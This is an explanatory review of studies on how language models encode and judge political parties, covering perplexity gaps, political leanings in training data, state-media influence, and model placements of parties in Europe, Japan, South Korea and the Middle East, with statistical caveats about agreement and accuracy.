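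In an earlier study, *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) had the five instruction-tuned models translate these speeches in all 420 directions between the 21 languages. They ranked the eight groups by translation quality in each direction, from 0 (worst) to 7 (best), so equal treatment would give each group an average of 3.5. On two automatic measures of quality, the European People's Party averaged between 4.4 and 6.7, and the radical left between 0.3 and 1.4.

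The differences between parties are again smaller than the ranking suggests. When Llama 3.1 70B translated speeches into English, it scored 41.6 out of 100 for overlap with the reference translation for the Socialists and Democrats and 39.8 for the radical left. The source language mattered far more, as the model scored 48.7 from Spanish and 33.2 from Lithuanian on the same speeches. A language's size explains only part of this gap, because translations from Romanian (48.7) and Bulgarian (44.6) scored higher than those from German (43.2) and French (42.8).

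The 2026 study also found that groups whose texts the models predicted less well tended to get worse translations. When the model had the source sentence, the rank correlations between prediction error and translation quality ranged from −0.52 to −0.95. Some link is to be expected, since a model rarely writes a sentence to which it assigns low probability. Without the source sentence, the correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.88. With only eight groups, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to pass the usual 5% significance test. Six of the 20 correlations without the source sentence did, all of them from Qwen models.

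### Does the difference come from pretraining?

Each base model's perplexities for the eight European groups correlated almost perfectly with those of its instruction-tuned version (0.99, or 0.97 for Gemma). Instruction tuning roughly quadrupled Gemma's perplexities but hardly changed the order of the groups. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the political differences stem from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, and that instruction tuning hardly affects them.

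The correlation is good evidence that instruction tuning did not create the differences in perplexity, but it does not show that the models were trained on too little text about the parties with high perplexity. Some texts are hard for any model to predict. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that measures perplexity on many kinds of text, orders them by median perplexity across models as a rough guide to their inherent difficulty. If a party's speakers use unusual words or broken sentences, a base model and its tuned version will both predict their speech poorly, however much text about the party was in the training data.

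Writing style can have a very large effect on perplexity. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) presented each medical fact in four styles, and average perplexity ranged from 8.6 for one style to 62.0 for another. Perplexity for the European groups ranged only from 17.7 to 21.7. A modest difference in style could produce a gap of that size, though the comparison is rough because the models and texts differ.

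Perplexity also depends on how much text about a subject a model saw in training. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) describes a series of models trained on text from successive periods. The word "COVID-19" had a very high perplexity in the models trained on text from before the pandemic and a very low one in those trained on later text. A reader therefore cannot tell from high perplexity alone whether little has been written about a party or the party writes in an unusual way.

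A third possible explanation is that parties talk about different topics. In the translation study, Lerner and Yvon used the parliamentary committee linked to each speech as a proxy for its topic. Both topic and party affected translation quality in most language pairs, so topic explains some of the difference between groups but probably not all of it.

These scores compare parties within a language, so they don't test whether models do worse in less-documented countries. The programmes include Armenian, Georgian and Turkish ones, but the scores show only whether one Georgian party's texts are harder to predict than another's, not whether Georgian parties' texts are harder overall than German ones. A direct test would count how often each party appears in a model's training text and compare that with how well the model predicts the party's programmes, after rewriting all the programmes in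 one style. Lerner and Yvon had no access to their models' training text.

Predicting a party's texts is also a different skill from describing the party. A model may predict Chega's sentences poorly and still place the party correctly on a left–right scale. Instruction tuning could also change how a chatbot describes a party without changing how parties rank by perplexity.

### The political content of training data

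A few developers publish their training text, so researchers can examine it directly. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the English text behind three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% of the pretraining documents had a political leaning, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The smaller datasets used for later training had 4.5 to 6.3 for every right-leaning one. In a test on news articles, the labelling missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

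They then compared the stances in the documents with the models' own answers to 239 policy statements from European voting advice applications, tools that match voters to parties. Across eight policy issues, the documents' stances and the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88. Most base models already showed this pattern. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, found a similar result for 32 cases before the US Supreme Court, where models' leanings aligned with the training text but not strongly with surveyed opinion. Both results are correlations, and neither study changed the training data to test whether the models' stances would change too.

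Every model predicted conservative programmes better than those of socialist and other left parties. This counts against the idea that nationalist programmes take more bits to encode because of a surplus of left-leaning text, since such a surplus should also make left parties' programmes easier to predict than conservative ones. The labels are probably too coarse to settle the matter, because a document in favour of renewable energy counts as left-leaning whether or not it resembles anything a socialist party would write.

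The supply of text also depends on which websites let AI companies collect it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined about 15,000 websites that Americans share online. Among sites that Democrats and Republicans share in similar proportions, 18.5% blocked OpenAI's crawler, the program that gathers pages for training, compared with about 7% of strongly partisan sites. Training data may therefore contain a smaller share of balanced coverage than a reader would find online.

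In less-resourced languages, a single government can supply a noticeable part of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a large public collection of web text, state media made up 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian, compared with well under 1% in English. Some of these outlets are editorially independent, such as the public broadcasters that account for 7.7% of pages in Norwegian Nynorsk. In Belarusian, however, about 60% of the state media pages came from outlets under government control. In such a language, a ruling party may be well documented while its opponents are described mainly by the government.

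Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, showed by experiment that training on state-scripted text can change a model's answers. In a public collection of Chinese web text, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with material that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents naming particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. The researchers then further trained the open model Llama 2 on state-scripted news articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect.

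## Placing European parties from their names alone

A more direct way to find out what a model has learned about a party is to give it the party's name and ask where the party stands. *Mapping (A)Ideology* (Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this for parties in up to 39 European countries, using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose training text ended in September 2021. The study covers German and French parties as well as parties in Bosnia, Moldova and North Macedonia, which get much less press coverage. If thin documentation makes the model less accurate, the effect might therefore already appear within Europe.

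### From pairs of names to a scale

Di Leo and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the names of two parties in their original language, along with each party's country, and asked it in English which was more right-wing in a given year. It could answer only "Party 1" or "Party 2". They repeated this for every possible pair, including parties from different countries, for each of the nine European Parliament election years from 1979 to 2019. The 229 parties in the expert sample for 2009, for example, make 26,106 pairs. The researchers asked each question seven times and kept the most common answer. Repeated answers agreed 93% of the time.

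They then turned the answers into a scale with a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that can also rank chess players from their wins and losses. Each party gets a score, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that GPT-3.5 judges one party to be further right than the other:

P(A further right than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability that A comes out further right is 50%. If A's score is 1 higher, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73, and if it is 3 higher, the probability is 0.95. A computer program finds the scores that best fit all the answers together. A party's score therefore rises more when GPT-3.5 puts it to the right of a far-right party than to the right of a communist one.

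These scores give the order of the parties and their relative spacing, but they don't share a unit with the experts' 0 to 10 scale, so the study can't detect exaggeration or compression. It can't detect omission either, because GPT-3.5 had to choose even between parties it barely knew. *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*, by Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues, reports that the model's answers had an average probability of 99.97%, so readers can't use its confidence to identify the parties it barely knew.

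The prompt also affected the results. When the researchers asked for the more left-wing party instead, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.78 to 0.92, depending on the sample. Starting the prompt with four correct answers from the expert survey cut GPT-3.5's correlation with the experts for 2009 from 0.78 to 0.44. A low correlation can therefore come from the prompt as well as from poor knowledge of the parties.

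### Agreement with experts, voters and manifestos

Di Leo and colleagues checked the scores against the Chapel Hill expert survey, voters' placements from the True European Voter surveys, and the Manifesto Project's left–right index. The index is the percentage of right-leaning statements in a programme minus the percentage of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. They also tested other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, whose training text ended in late 2023.

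In autumn 2026, *JEV versus LLMs* repeated all 347,801 comparisons, once each, with three newer models. GPT-6 Luna is a low-cost OpenAI model, and Qwen3.8-27B is a fairly small model that anyone can download. JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. These are the average correlations over the election years for which each key has data:

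| Model | Experts | Voters | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| JEV | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

Every model's placements agreed most with those of experts or voters and least with those based on manifestos. GPT-4o, released in 2024, still has the highest correlation with experts, but the 2026 replication left out the most capable current models, which might do better.

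Some small models failed at the task. Mistral 7B reached a correlation of only 0.39 with the experts, and Falcon 7B answered "Party 1" every time. GPT-4o ordered the same parties well, so a poor result doesn't show that little has been written about them.

The age of the election made little difference to how closely GPT-3.5's placements matched the experts'. The correlation was 0.77 for 1984 and 0.78 for 2019, even though far less text from 1984 is online. However, the 1984 sample covers only 18 countries, and people have had decades since then to write about those countries' parties.

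Di Leo and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 on elections held after its training text ended, for which only manifesto scores were available. Its placements correlated with those scores at about 0.5. Its correlations with manifestos for past elections ranged from 0.44 to 0.60, so there is no clear decline, although Di Leo and colleagues describe the new result as lower. Many of the parties had existed for years, so the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-3.5 would place new ones.

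### Regions and language families

The researchers broke down GPT-3.5's results for 2009 by region and by the main language family of each country:

| Parties from | Experts | Voters | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western and Northern Europe | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Southern Europe | 0.83 | 0.77 | −0.11 |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Germanic-speaking countries | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
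| Romance-speaking countries | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Slavic-speaking countries | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.27 |

Di Leo and colleagues conclude that agreement with experts and voters is stable across Europe, while agreement with manifestos is lower in Southern European and Slavic-speaking countries. Their conclusion broadly holds for experts, although GPT-3.5's agreement with them was about 0.10 lower in Central and Eastern Europe than elsewhere, and about 0.15 lower in Slavic-speaking countries than in the other two language groups. Thin documentation would produce a drop in that direction. Agreement with voters, however, was lowest in the West.

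The low Western figure probably reflects a fault in the voter data. On a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), the far-right Austrian Freedom Party scores 0.32 and its breakaway, the Alliance for the Future of Austria, scores 0.28. Austrian voters are unlikely to see either party as left-wing, so someone may have reversed the scale. Without these two parties, the Western correlation rises from 0.51 to 0.66. The voter comparison for 2009 also covers only 75 parties across Europe, so a few can change a regional figure a lot.

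The negative correlation in Southern Europe comes from two Greek parties. The Manifesto Project's data give the Communist Party of Greece a score of 70.59, far to the right, and the Coalition of the Radical Left 21.43. Di Leo and colleagues suspect the coders made a typing mistake. When they removed both parties, the correlation rose from −0.11 to 0.55, close to the Western figure.

They found no such simple explanation for the Slavic-speaking countries, where removing the two worst-fitting parties raised the correlation only from 0.27 to 0.37.

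### Weaker models or weaker manifesto scores?

GPT-4o's correlation with experts was 0.14 higher than GPT-3.5's, but its correlation with manifestos was only 0.05 higher. This suggests that a lack of information about the parties doesn't explain the models' poor agreement with manifestos, because if it did, better models should agree much more.

The experts' placements don't agree closely with the manifesto scores either. The correlation was 0.44 for 2009 and averaged about 0.63 over eight election years. For the parties the experts placed, JEV's correlation with the manifesto scores was almost the same, at 0.62.

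How closely a model's answers match left–right scores from party manifestos also depends heavily on how researchers calculate those scores. Di Leo and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's answers for 2009 with the scores that four formulas gave the same manifestos, and the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.69. The best-fitting formula allows for goals that nearly all parties share, such as economic growth. The comparison pools all the countries, so it doesn't show whether a better formula would close the gap in the Slavic-speaking ones.

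The parties' manifestos seem to contain the missing information. In *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, Benoit and Laver describe earlier work in which three models summarised the part of each manifesto about an issue and then scored the party's position. On five issues, the models' scores correlated with experts' placements at about 0.90, though some of this agreement may come from the models recognising the parties and using information from their training. Benoit and Laver's own collection of manifestos, which builds on that work, covers 21 countries, including eight in Central and Eastern Europe.

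Weak manifesto scores therefore probably explain most of the shortfall, but thinner knowledge of some parties may explain part of it. The Manifesto Project covers countries that the expert survey skipped in some years, so *JEV versus LLMs* compared parties that were in that year's survey with parties that were not. JEV's correlation with the manifesto scores was 0.62 for the first group and 0.47 for the second. The difference of 0.15 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.26.

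Of the 966 omitted parties, counting each party once per election year, 774 came from countries that the experts had not covered that year. This is the closest the study comes to comparing better- and less-documented European countries, and the result is in the direction expected if thin documentation mattered. But the result could also arise because JEV memorised the published expert placements, which would help only with parties in the survey, or because the Manifesto Project's coding is less accurate in the countries that the experts did not cover.

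### Parties with misleading names

Di Leo and colleagues listed the five parties that most lowered GPT-3.5's correlation with the experts for 2009. GPT-3.5's scores run from roughly −6 (left) to 6 (right).

| Party | Country | Experts (0 to 10) | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement for Rights and Freedoms | Bulgaria | 4.3 | −4.8 |
| Swedish People's Party | Finland | 6.8 | −3.3 |
| Front Party | Lithuania | 1.2 | 0.3 |
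| Democratic Unitarian Coalition | Portugal | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| Galician Nationalist Bloc | Spain | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The researchers saw no pattern in the ideology or location of these parties, but one possible pattern is that their names are poor guides to their politics. The Galician Nationalist Bloc is a left-wing party, but "nationalist" usually suggests the right. Communists lead the Portuguese coalition, but its name doesn't mention them. The Bulgarian party draws much of its support from the Turkish minority and sits near the centre, but its name sounds like that of a civil rights group.

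Two parties whose GPT-3.5 scores poorly match their manifesto scores follow the same pattern. GPT-3.5 gave Bosnia's Alliance of Independent Social Democrats, a Serb nationalist party, one of the most left-wing scores, −4.7. It placed the Christian Social Party of Switzerland well to the right, at 3.0, although the party's manifesto score is left-wing.

GPT-3.5 may have fallen back on stereotypes suggested by the names. Most of these parties come from countries with plenty of political text, but several represent a region or a minority and may get little attention outside that region or group. This is only a conjecture based on a handful of the worst cases from one old model, and it doesn't explain the error on the Swedish People's Party. Researchers could test it by replacing party names with abbreviations and checking whether the errors change.

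### The reputation objection

A model may repeat how journalists, scholars and rivals describe a party without information on what the party proposes. Experts read some of the same descriptions, so they and the model could agree, and make the same mistakes, because they share sources. Di Leo and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and say GPT-3.5 measures a party's reputation more than its policy.

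In a regression on 873 pairings of a party and an election year, an increase of one standard deviation in a party's expert score was associated with a rise of 1.74 in GPT-3.5's score, with the manifesto score held constant. The same increase in the manifesto score, with the expert score held constant, was associated with a rise of only 0.23. Two parties with the same expert score therefore got nearly the same score from GPT-3.5, even if the Manifesto Project rated one party's programme as considerably more right-wing.

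A party's reputation can also be slow to change when its positions do. In most periods, changes in GPT-3.5's scores from one election to the next had no detectable correlation with changes in the expert, voter or manifesto scores. This fits the objection but is weak evidence for it, because changes in the manifesto and voter scores mostly did not match changes in the expert scores either.

A party's reputation may be a better guide to its position than its programme if, for example, it promises moderation but votes for radical laws. Benoit and Laver point out that a manifesto is a strategic document, and that experts can consider more than a party's official statements. So the strength of the objection depends on where the reputation comes from. Hundreds of journalists and scholars write about a large German party and can correct one another, which is less likely for a small party with little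 coverage.

A model could also agree with the experts because it has memorised their published placements. Di Leo and colleagues searched 103 releases of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that many developers use for training. They found mostly codebooks and other documentation, and hardly any raw data from their three answer keys. That makes simple copying less likely for GPT-3.5, but OpenAI doesn't disclose its full training data. The risk is greater for newer models. *JEV versus LLMs* notes that the original study's public files list the placements next to the party names, so a model from 2026 could have learned from them.

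### Compression when models code manifestos

Giving a model a party's programme makes it less dependent on the party's reputation, but it can cause other errors. In *Using Generative AI to Calculate Party Positions*, Caliskan, Huang and colleagues (2024) had models do the work of the Manifesto Project's coders on 84 manifestos from Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, containing 140,432 statements. Five models, including GPT-3.5, Gemini 1 and Llama 3, received one statement at a time with the full list of policy categories and chose the best match. The researchers then calculated each party's left–right index from these choices.

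On average, the models scored left-wing and right-wing manifestos as 73.64% less extreme than the human coders did. At that rate, a party that human coders scored at 30 would get about 8 from the models. Caliskan and colleagues conclude that models can't yet replace human coders for this purpose.

A model can compress scores this way without mistaking left for right. Suppose human coders find that 40% of a programme leans right, 10% leans left and the rest is neutral, for a score of 30. If a model moves three-quarters of the left- and right-leaning statements into neutral categories, it will count 10% as right-leaning and 2.5% as left-leaning, and the score will fall to 7.5. This kind of shift appears in some of the published examples. Human coders put a German sentence about fighting unemployment in a category for support of labour groups, which counts as left-wing, while a model chose "Economic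 Goals", which counts as neither left nor right.

The models also had less information than the human coders, who could read each sentence in context. Caliskan and colleagues note that some sentences mean little on their own and that the human codes are sometimes wrong. The models' compression may therefore come partly from the procedure. Thin documentation is an unlikely cause, because the three countries are among the best documented in the world.

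### Small parties in Germany

Many of the parties in one German test are not well documented, although the country and its language are. The test is part of *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of language model tests for the German public sector by staff at the state-owned company Bundesdruckerei. It uses the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application from the Federal Agency for Civic Education. Before each major election, parties respond to 30 to 40 policy propositions with "agree", "disagree" or "neither".

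Dalerci and colleagues asked 39 models, in German, how each party would answer each proposition. The answer key contains 4,788 positions of 64 parties from the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. It records what the parties say they want, so it depends less on reputation than an expert survey does.

The best models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini, were right 67.1% of the time. The tenth-best model reached 60.1%, and the median for small European models was 31.2%. Random guessing among three answers would score about 33.3%, and always choosing the most common answer would do at least as well.

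A model that places parties accurately on the left–right scale doesn't necessarily get their policies right. On the European left–right comparisons, GPT-4o had an average correlation with experts of 0.91, against 0.75 for GPT-4o Mini. But it was right for 62.4% of the German positions, almost five points behind GPT-4o Mini. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different prompts and parties. Still, a model that relied on parties' reputations could order them well and get many of their specific policies wrong.

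Dalerci and colleagues report accuracy by model size and developer region, but not by party size. Their totals still allow a rough estimate for small parties. A party that answered 40 propositions in each of the four elections would contribute 160 positions, so the seven or so parties with seats in the federal parliament can account for at most about a quarter of the total. The overall score therefore mostly reflects parties without seats. Even if the best models got every position of the parties in parliament right, they would need to get roughly 56% of the others right to reach 67.1% overall.

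Those models therefore do considerably better than random guessing on small German parties, though perhaps much worse than they do on large ones. A breakdown by party would nearly isolate the effect of thin documentation, because the country, language and type of answer key would stay the same. It would still need to account for ideology, since small parties often combine positions in unusual ways that are harder to guess.

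## Placing parties in Japan, South Korea and the Middle East

Trained coders have analysed the election programmes of Japanese and South Korean parties, so Attia and Chudziak could check whether models' answers about those parties were correct. Most parties in the Middle East and North Africa have no such record, so Gara instead measured whether different models gave the same answers about them.

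### Ordering four parties and placing one

Attia and Chudziak took the four largest parties in each country, among them Japan's Liberal Democratic Party and South Korea's Justice Party, and ten policy issues such as the military, the environment and the welfare state. Their answer key was the Manifesto Project's measure of salience, the share of a party's programme that deals with the issue. They sorted the shares into four levels:

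| Share of the programme | Level |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | Not a stated priority |
| 1% to 5% | Minor emphasis |
| 5% to 10% | Moderate emphasis |
| Over 10% | Core priority |

Seven models, including Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, answered two kinds of name-only question. A placement question named one party and asked how much emphasis it put on an issue. An ordering question named all four of a country's parties and asked which put the most emphasis on the issue and which the least. Each question went to the model in a separate session, so no answer could influence another. These are the results for nine issues, without the misleadingly named "Economic Goals":

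| Task | Models correct | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party at the exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The last column gives the score from always choosing the same answer, whichever one scores best. Raw accuracy is misleading without this baseline. The models scored about 58% both at naming the party with the most emphasis and at placing a party within one level, but that score is good for the first task and poor for the second. "Not a stated priority" was the correct level in 37.9% of the placement questions, so always giving that answer would have beaten all seven models, the best of which chose the correct level 26.4% of the time. If answers one level off also count, the best fixed answer is "minor emphasis",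 which is wrong only for core priorities.

The baseline for ordering is too easy to beat. It always names the same party, so it is wrong on every question about the other country and scores below the 25% expected from random guessing. A fairer baseline would name one party for Japan and one for South Korea, which the published figures imply would score roughly 39% to 44%. The models still did better than that, and on the six issues where the parties clearly differed, they correctly identified which party emphasized the issue most in 69.6% of cases.

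The placement scores also count a refusal as a wrong answer, although the prompt told the models to say when they were unsure. Claude Sonnet declined 39 of its 72 placement questions and got 15 of the other 33 right, or 45%. The other six models were right on 17% to 29% of the questions they answered. Claude may have mainly declined questions about parties and issues on which it was less accurate, though 33 answers are too few to be sure.

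### The direction of the errors

The models mostly overstated how much parties cared about an issue. They called the issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2% of cases, when it actually was one in 33.7%.

This pushed parties up the scale without scrambling their order. Attia and Chudziak ranked each country's parties by the levels a model had given them separately. Only 24.3% of the levels they used were correct, but in the 36 cases where the levels put a single party on top, it was the correct one 52.8% of the time. Direct ordering questions on the same cases did about as well, at 60.0%.

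Attia and Chudziak suggest that this reflects what people write. Journalists often say that one party cares more about welfare than its rivals, but they rarely say what percentage of its programme is about welfare. A model could learn from such text how parties rank without learning the percentages.

The labels may also have lowered the placement scores. By Attia and Chudziak's description, the questions gave the four levels in words, without the percentages behind them. If a party devotes 4% of a long programme to the military, that may be a whole chapter, and a reader could reasonably call it a moderate focus, but it counts as minor in the answer key. The scores may therefore understate the models' knowledge of the parties. The key also dates from the elections of 2021 in Japan and 2020 in South Korea, so a model that correctly described a party's current priorities could be marked wrong.

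The researchers checked whether the models had confused parties with each other by examining the 133 answers that were at least two levels off. If they had, these answers should have matched a rival's true level more often than expected by chance. They matched in 15.8% of cases, against 19.2% expected by chance, so there was no sign of confusion. The test is weak, though, because parties often share a level and because it excludes swaps between parties one level apart, where the answers would be only one level off.

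### Supplying the answer

Attia and Chudziak then repeated every question, adding a short text before it that gave the correct levels of all four parties on that issue. Placement accuracy rose from 22.4% to 95.6%. This shows that the models could use the scale and that the scoring worked. It doesn't show how well a chatbot with web search would do, because the prompt already contained the answer. A chatbot that found a programme or a news article would still have to judge the party's emphasis from the text.

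Judging how important an issue is to a party is hard even with a full programme from a European party. Benoit and Laver gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 246 programmes from 21 European countries and asked it to rate the importance of six issues in each, on a scale from 0 to 10. Its average score was 9.5 for economic policy and 9.4 for social policy. Across the six issues, its scores had an average correlation of 0.43 with experts' ratings of importance. In the earlier work, the correlation for party positions was about 0.90.

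The correlation rose slightly, to 0.48, when Gemini had to divide a fixed total among the six issues. It reached 0.63 when Benoit and Laver rescaled the experts' ratings in the same way, though only 72 programmes had the necessary ratings. The programmes themselves may explain part of the remaining gap. Gemini's scores and the Manifesto Project's hand coding both gave economic and social policy more weight than the experts did, which suggests that parties write at length about these subjects whatever their real priorities.

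A model can therefore disagree with experts about parties' priorities even when it is given the text, so a poor result on salience may not be due to thin documentation. But the European study did not find the overstatement seen in Japan and South Korea. Attia and Chudziak used the Manifesto Project's coding as their answer key, and by that standard Gemini did not give economic and social policy too much weight. The European results also suggest that asking for comparisons does not always help. When Gemini compared the six issues in pairs, the correlation with experts fell to 0.27, probably because a near tie counted as a full win. Comparing several parties on one issue may work better than comparing several issues within one party.

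The Japanese and South Korean study cannot show whether models place parties less accurately when there is less documentation about them. It has no Western comparison group, so the same models might have placed German parties just as badly. All the prompts were in English, so it doesn't test models in Japanese or Korean. The main study also left out minor parties, for which any effect should be largest, because the pilot had found that models had limited knowledge of them. The pilot comes closest to providing evidence on the question, but Attia and Chudziak give no figures for it.

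### Nine models on Middle Eastern parties

Gara treats each model as one member of a panel, like a political scientist in an expert survey. The nine models come from eight laboratories in the United States and China and include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3. In June 2026 they scored 80 parties in 15 countries on up to 16 scales, each running from −10 to +10. The scales include some that are familiar in the West, such as state against market, and regional ones such as pan-Arabism (how far a party bases its politics on solidarity among Arabs).

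The models scored parties using what they had learned in training and a written definition of each scale. They normally scored a party's stated positions, but on democracy, civil liberties and press freedom they scored the record of any party that had governed. A model that did not know a party was told to guess and report low confidence. The panel's scores therefore can't show when a model would have left a party out, and a guess counts as much as an informed score.

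Gara measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic for comparing raters:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement comes from scores that different models gave the same party on the same scale. The expected disagreement comes from pairs of scores picked at random from the whole table. For numerical scales, both are average squared differences. If the average is 7 for the same party and scale and 50 for random pairs, α is 1 − 7/50 = 0.86. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

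The panel's α was 0.86, or 0.87 when calculated from only the order of the scores. Two models typically differed by about 2 points. The coefficient is high partly because the parties differ so much from one another, which makes the expected disagreement large. A model could probably match the others on many scores using little more than whether a party was Islamist or secular, Arab or Israeli.

Agreement also varied a lot between scales:

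| Scale | Parties scored | Average gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Palestinian question | 80 | 1.3 |
| State and religion | 80 | 1.8 |
| Economic | 80 | 2.0 |
| Liberal democracy | 80 | 2.3 |
| Regime stance | 76 | 2.9 |
| Pan-Arabism | 66 | 3.2 |
| Sectarian power-sharing | 11 | 4.0 |

Gara notes that the models agreed most where parties state their positions loudly and often, and least on several of the regional scales that the panel was meant to cover. When he examined the widest disagreements, he found that many came from the question itself. Thin documentation could also produce this pattern, if models have read less about sectarian power-sharing than about taxes.

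### Which regime the question means

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham is the Islamist armed group that overthrew Syria's Ba'athist government and now rules the country. The regime scale runs from −10 for a party that opposes the country's basic political order to +10 for one that supports it. Five models scored the group at −10 or −9, and the other four between +7 and +8.

The scores differ because the models applied "the regime" to different governments. Those with scores near −10 applied it to the government that the group had overthrown, and the rest applied it to the government that the group now runs. Outdated training text does not appear to explain the difference, even though the group took power only recently, because the reasons given at both ends of the scale all describe a group that overthrew the old order and now governs.

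No single number describes these answers well. Their average is about −2, a nearly neutral score that no model gave. Their median is −9, but it would have been at least +7 if just one of the five low-scoring models had interpreted the question the other way. Gara's dataset marks such scores as contested and gives a range.

Ennahda, a religious party in Tunisia, split the models the same way, by 15 points. It opposes President Kais Saied's political order but defends the one under the earlier constitution, which it helped to write.

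To see how common this was, Gara had three language models classify the cause of the disagreement for the 22 parties that divided the panel most on this scale. They attributed 64% to interpretation, 18% to conflicting facts and 18% to confusion about the definition. The classifiers agreed in 76% of comparisons. Because they are also language models, they may share the panel's blind spots. The exercise also cannot detect factual errors that all nine models share, since these cause no disagreement.

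Such splits occur even for parties that get a lot of press coverage, such as Hezbollah. The models' scores for it on sectarian power-sharing, which divides public offices among religious communities, were 13 or 14 points apart. Some models scored Hezbollah on its stated criticism of this system, and others on its sectarian character.

Clearer definitions help in some cases. One model, given no definition, scored Israel's Likud +4 for commitment to liberal democracy on the grounds that it takes part in elections. The score fell to −3 when the definition covered how a party uses power. Adding definitions also reduced the average gap between the two models Gara tested most closely, from 2.81 to 2.50 points. No definition can settle which Syrian regime a party should be scored against, because that is a political choice.

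### Where left and right do not fit

The left–right scale also fits parties in the region poorly. For *Party systems and ideological cleavages in the Middle East and North Africa*, Aydogan (2021) surveyed 205 experts on the largest parties in 12 countries. They placed Hezbollah left of centre although it is Islamist, perhaps because it favours a larger state role in the economy than Lebanon's other main parties do. They placed Nidaa Tounes, a secular Tunisian party, on the right beside Ennahda, but rated Ennahda as the more left-wing of the two on national identity versus minority rights.

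A model that applied a European pattern, with religious parties on the right and secular ones to their left, would probably misplace these parties. In Aydogan's analysis, the experts' overall left-right placement of a party depended to a similar degree on its views about religion, political reform and the economy, although the estimate for the economy was less certain. Two raters who weigh these views differently could place the same party very differently even if both had their facts right.

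In Japan, the meanings of political labels seem to be changing. *Ideological Perception Gap*, a Nippon.com article, reports that many younger voters call the Japanese Communist Party conservative and that the traditional left–right classification means little to them. A model that puts the party on the far left will match how political scientists place it but may confuse a young voter who asks.

### Why agreement does not show accuracy

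Krippendorff's alpha measures reliability, not validity, so adding the same error to every score in the table would leave alpha unchanged. The models in the Japanese and South Korean study made this kind of error by overstating parties' emphasis. The researchers could see it only because they could compare the models' output with coded party programmes.

Expert surveys average their raters because independent mistakes tend to cancel, but mistakes that the raters share remain in the average. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics:

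effective number of raters = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent raters. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent raters of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Using different companies' models helped little, and Claude and Gemini made the most similar errors.

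Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to about 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters. The estimate is rough because the panels were simulated and the same people's majority view defined the correct answers.

Better models still tend to make the same errors as one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent raters would. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was only 0.07, so a panel that mixes strong and weak models may provide more independent information.

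Neither experiment involved political parties, and the overlap may be larger or smaller for them. Calculating the overlap for Gara's panel requires an answer key, because the formula depends on which scores are wrong.

As a substitute, Gara compared models built in China with models built in the United States, which should disagree if the models shared an American view of the region. The average gap between the two groups was never more than 0.3 points larger than the gap within them on any scale. This rules out a large national difference, but Chinese companies may train their models on much of the same English-language text, in which case all nine models would share its errors.

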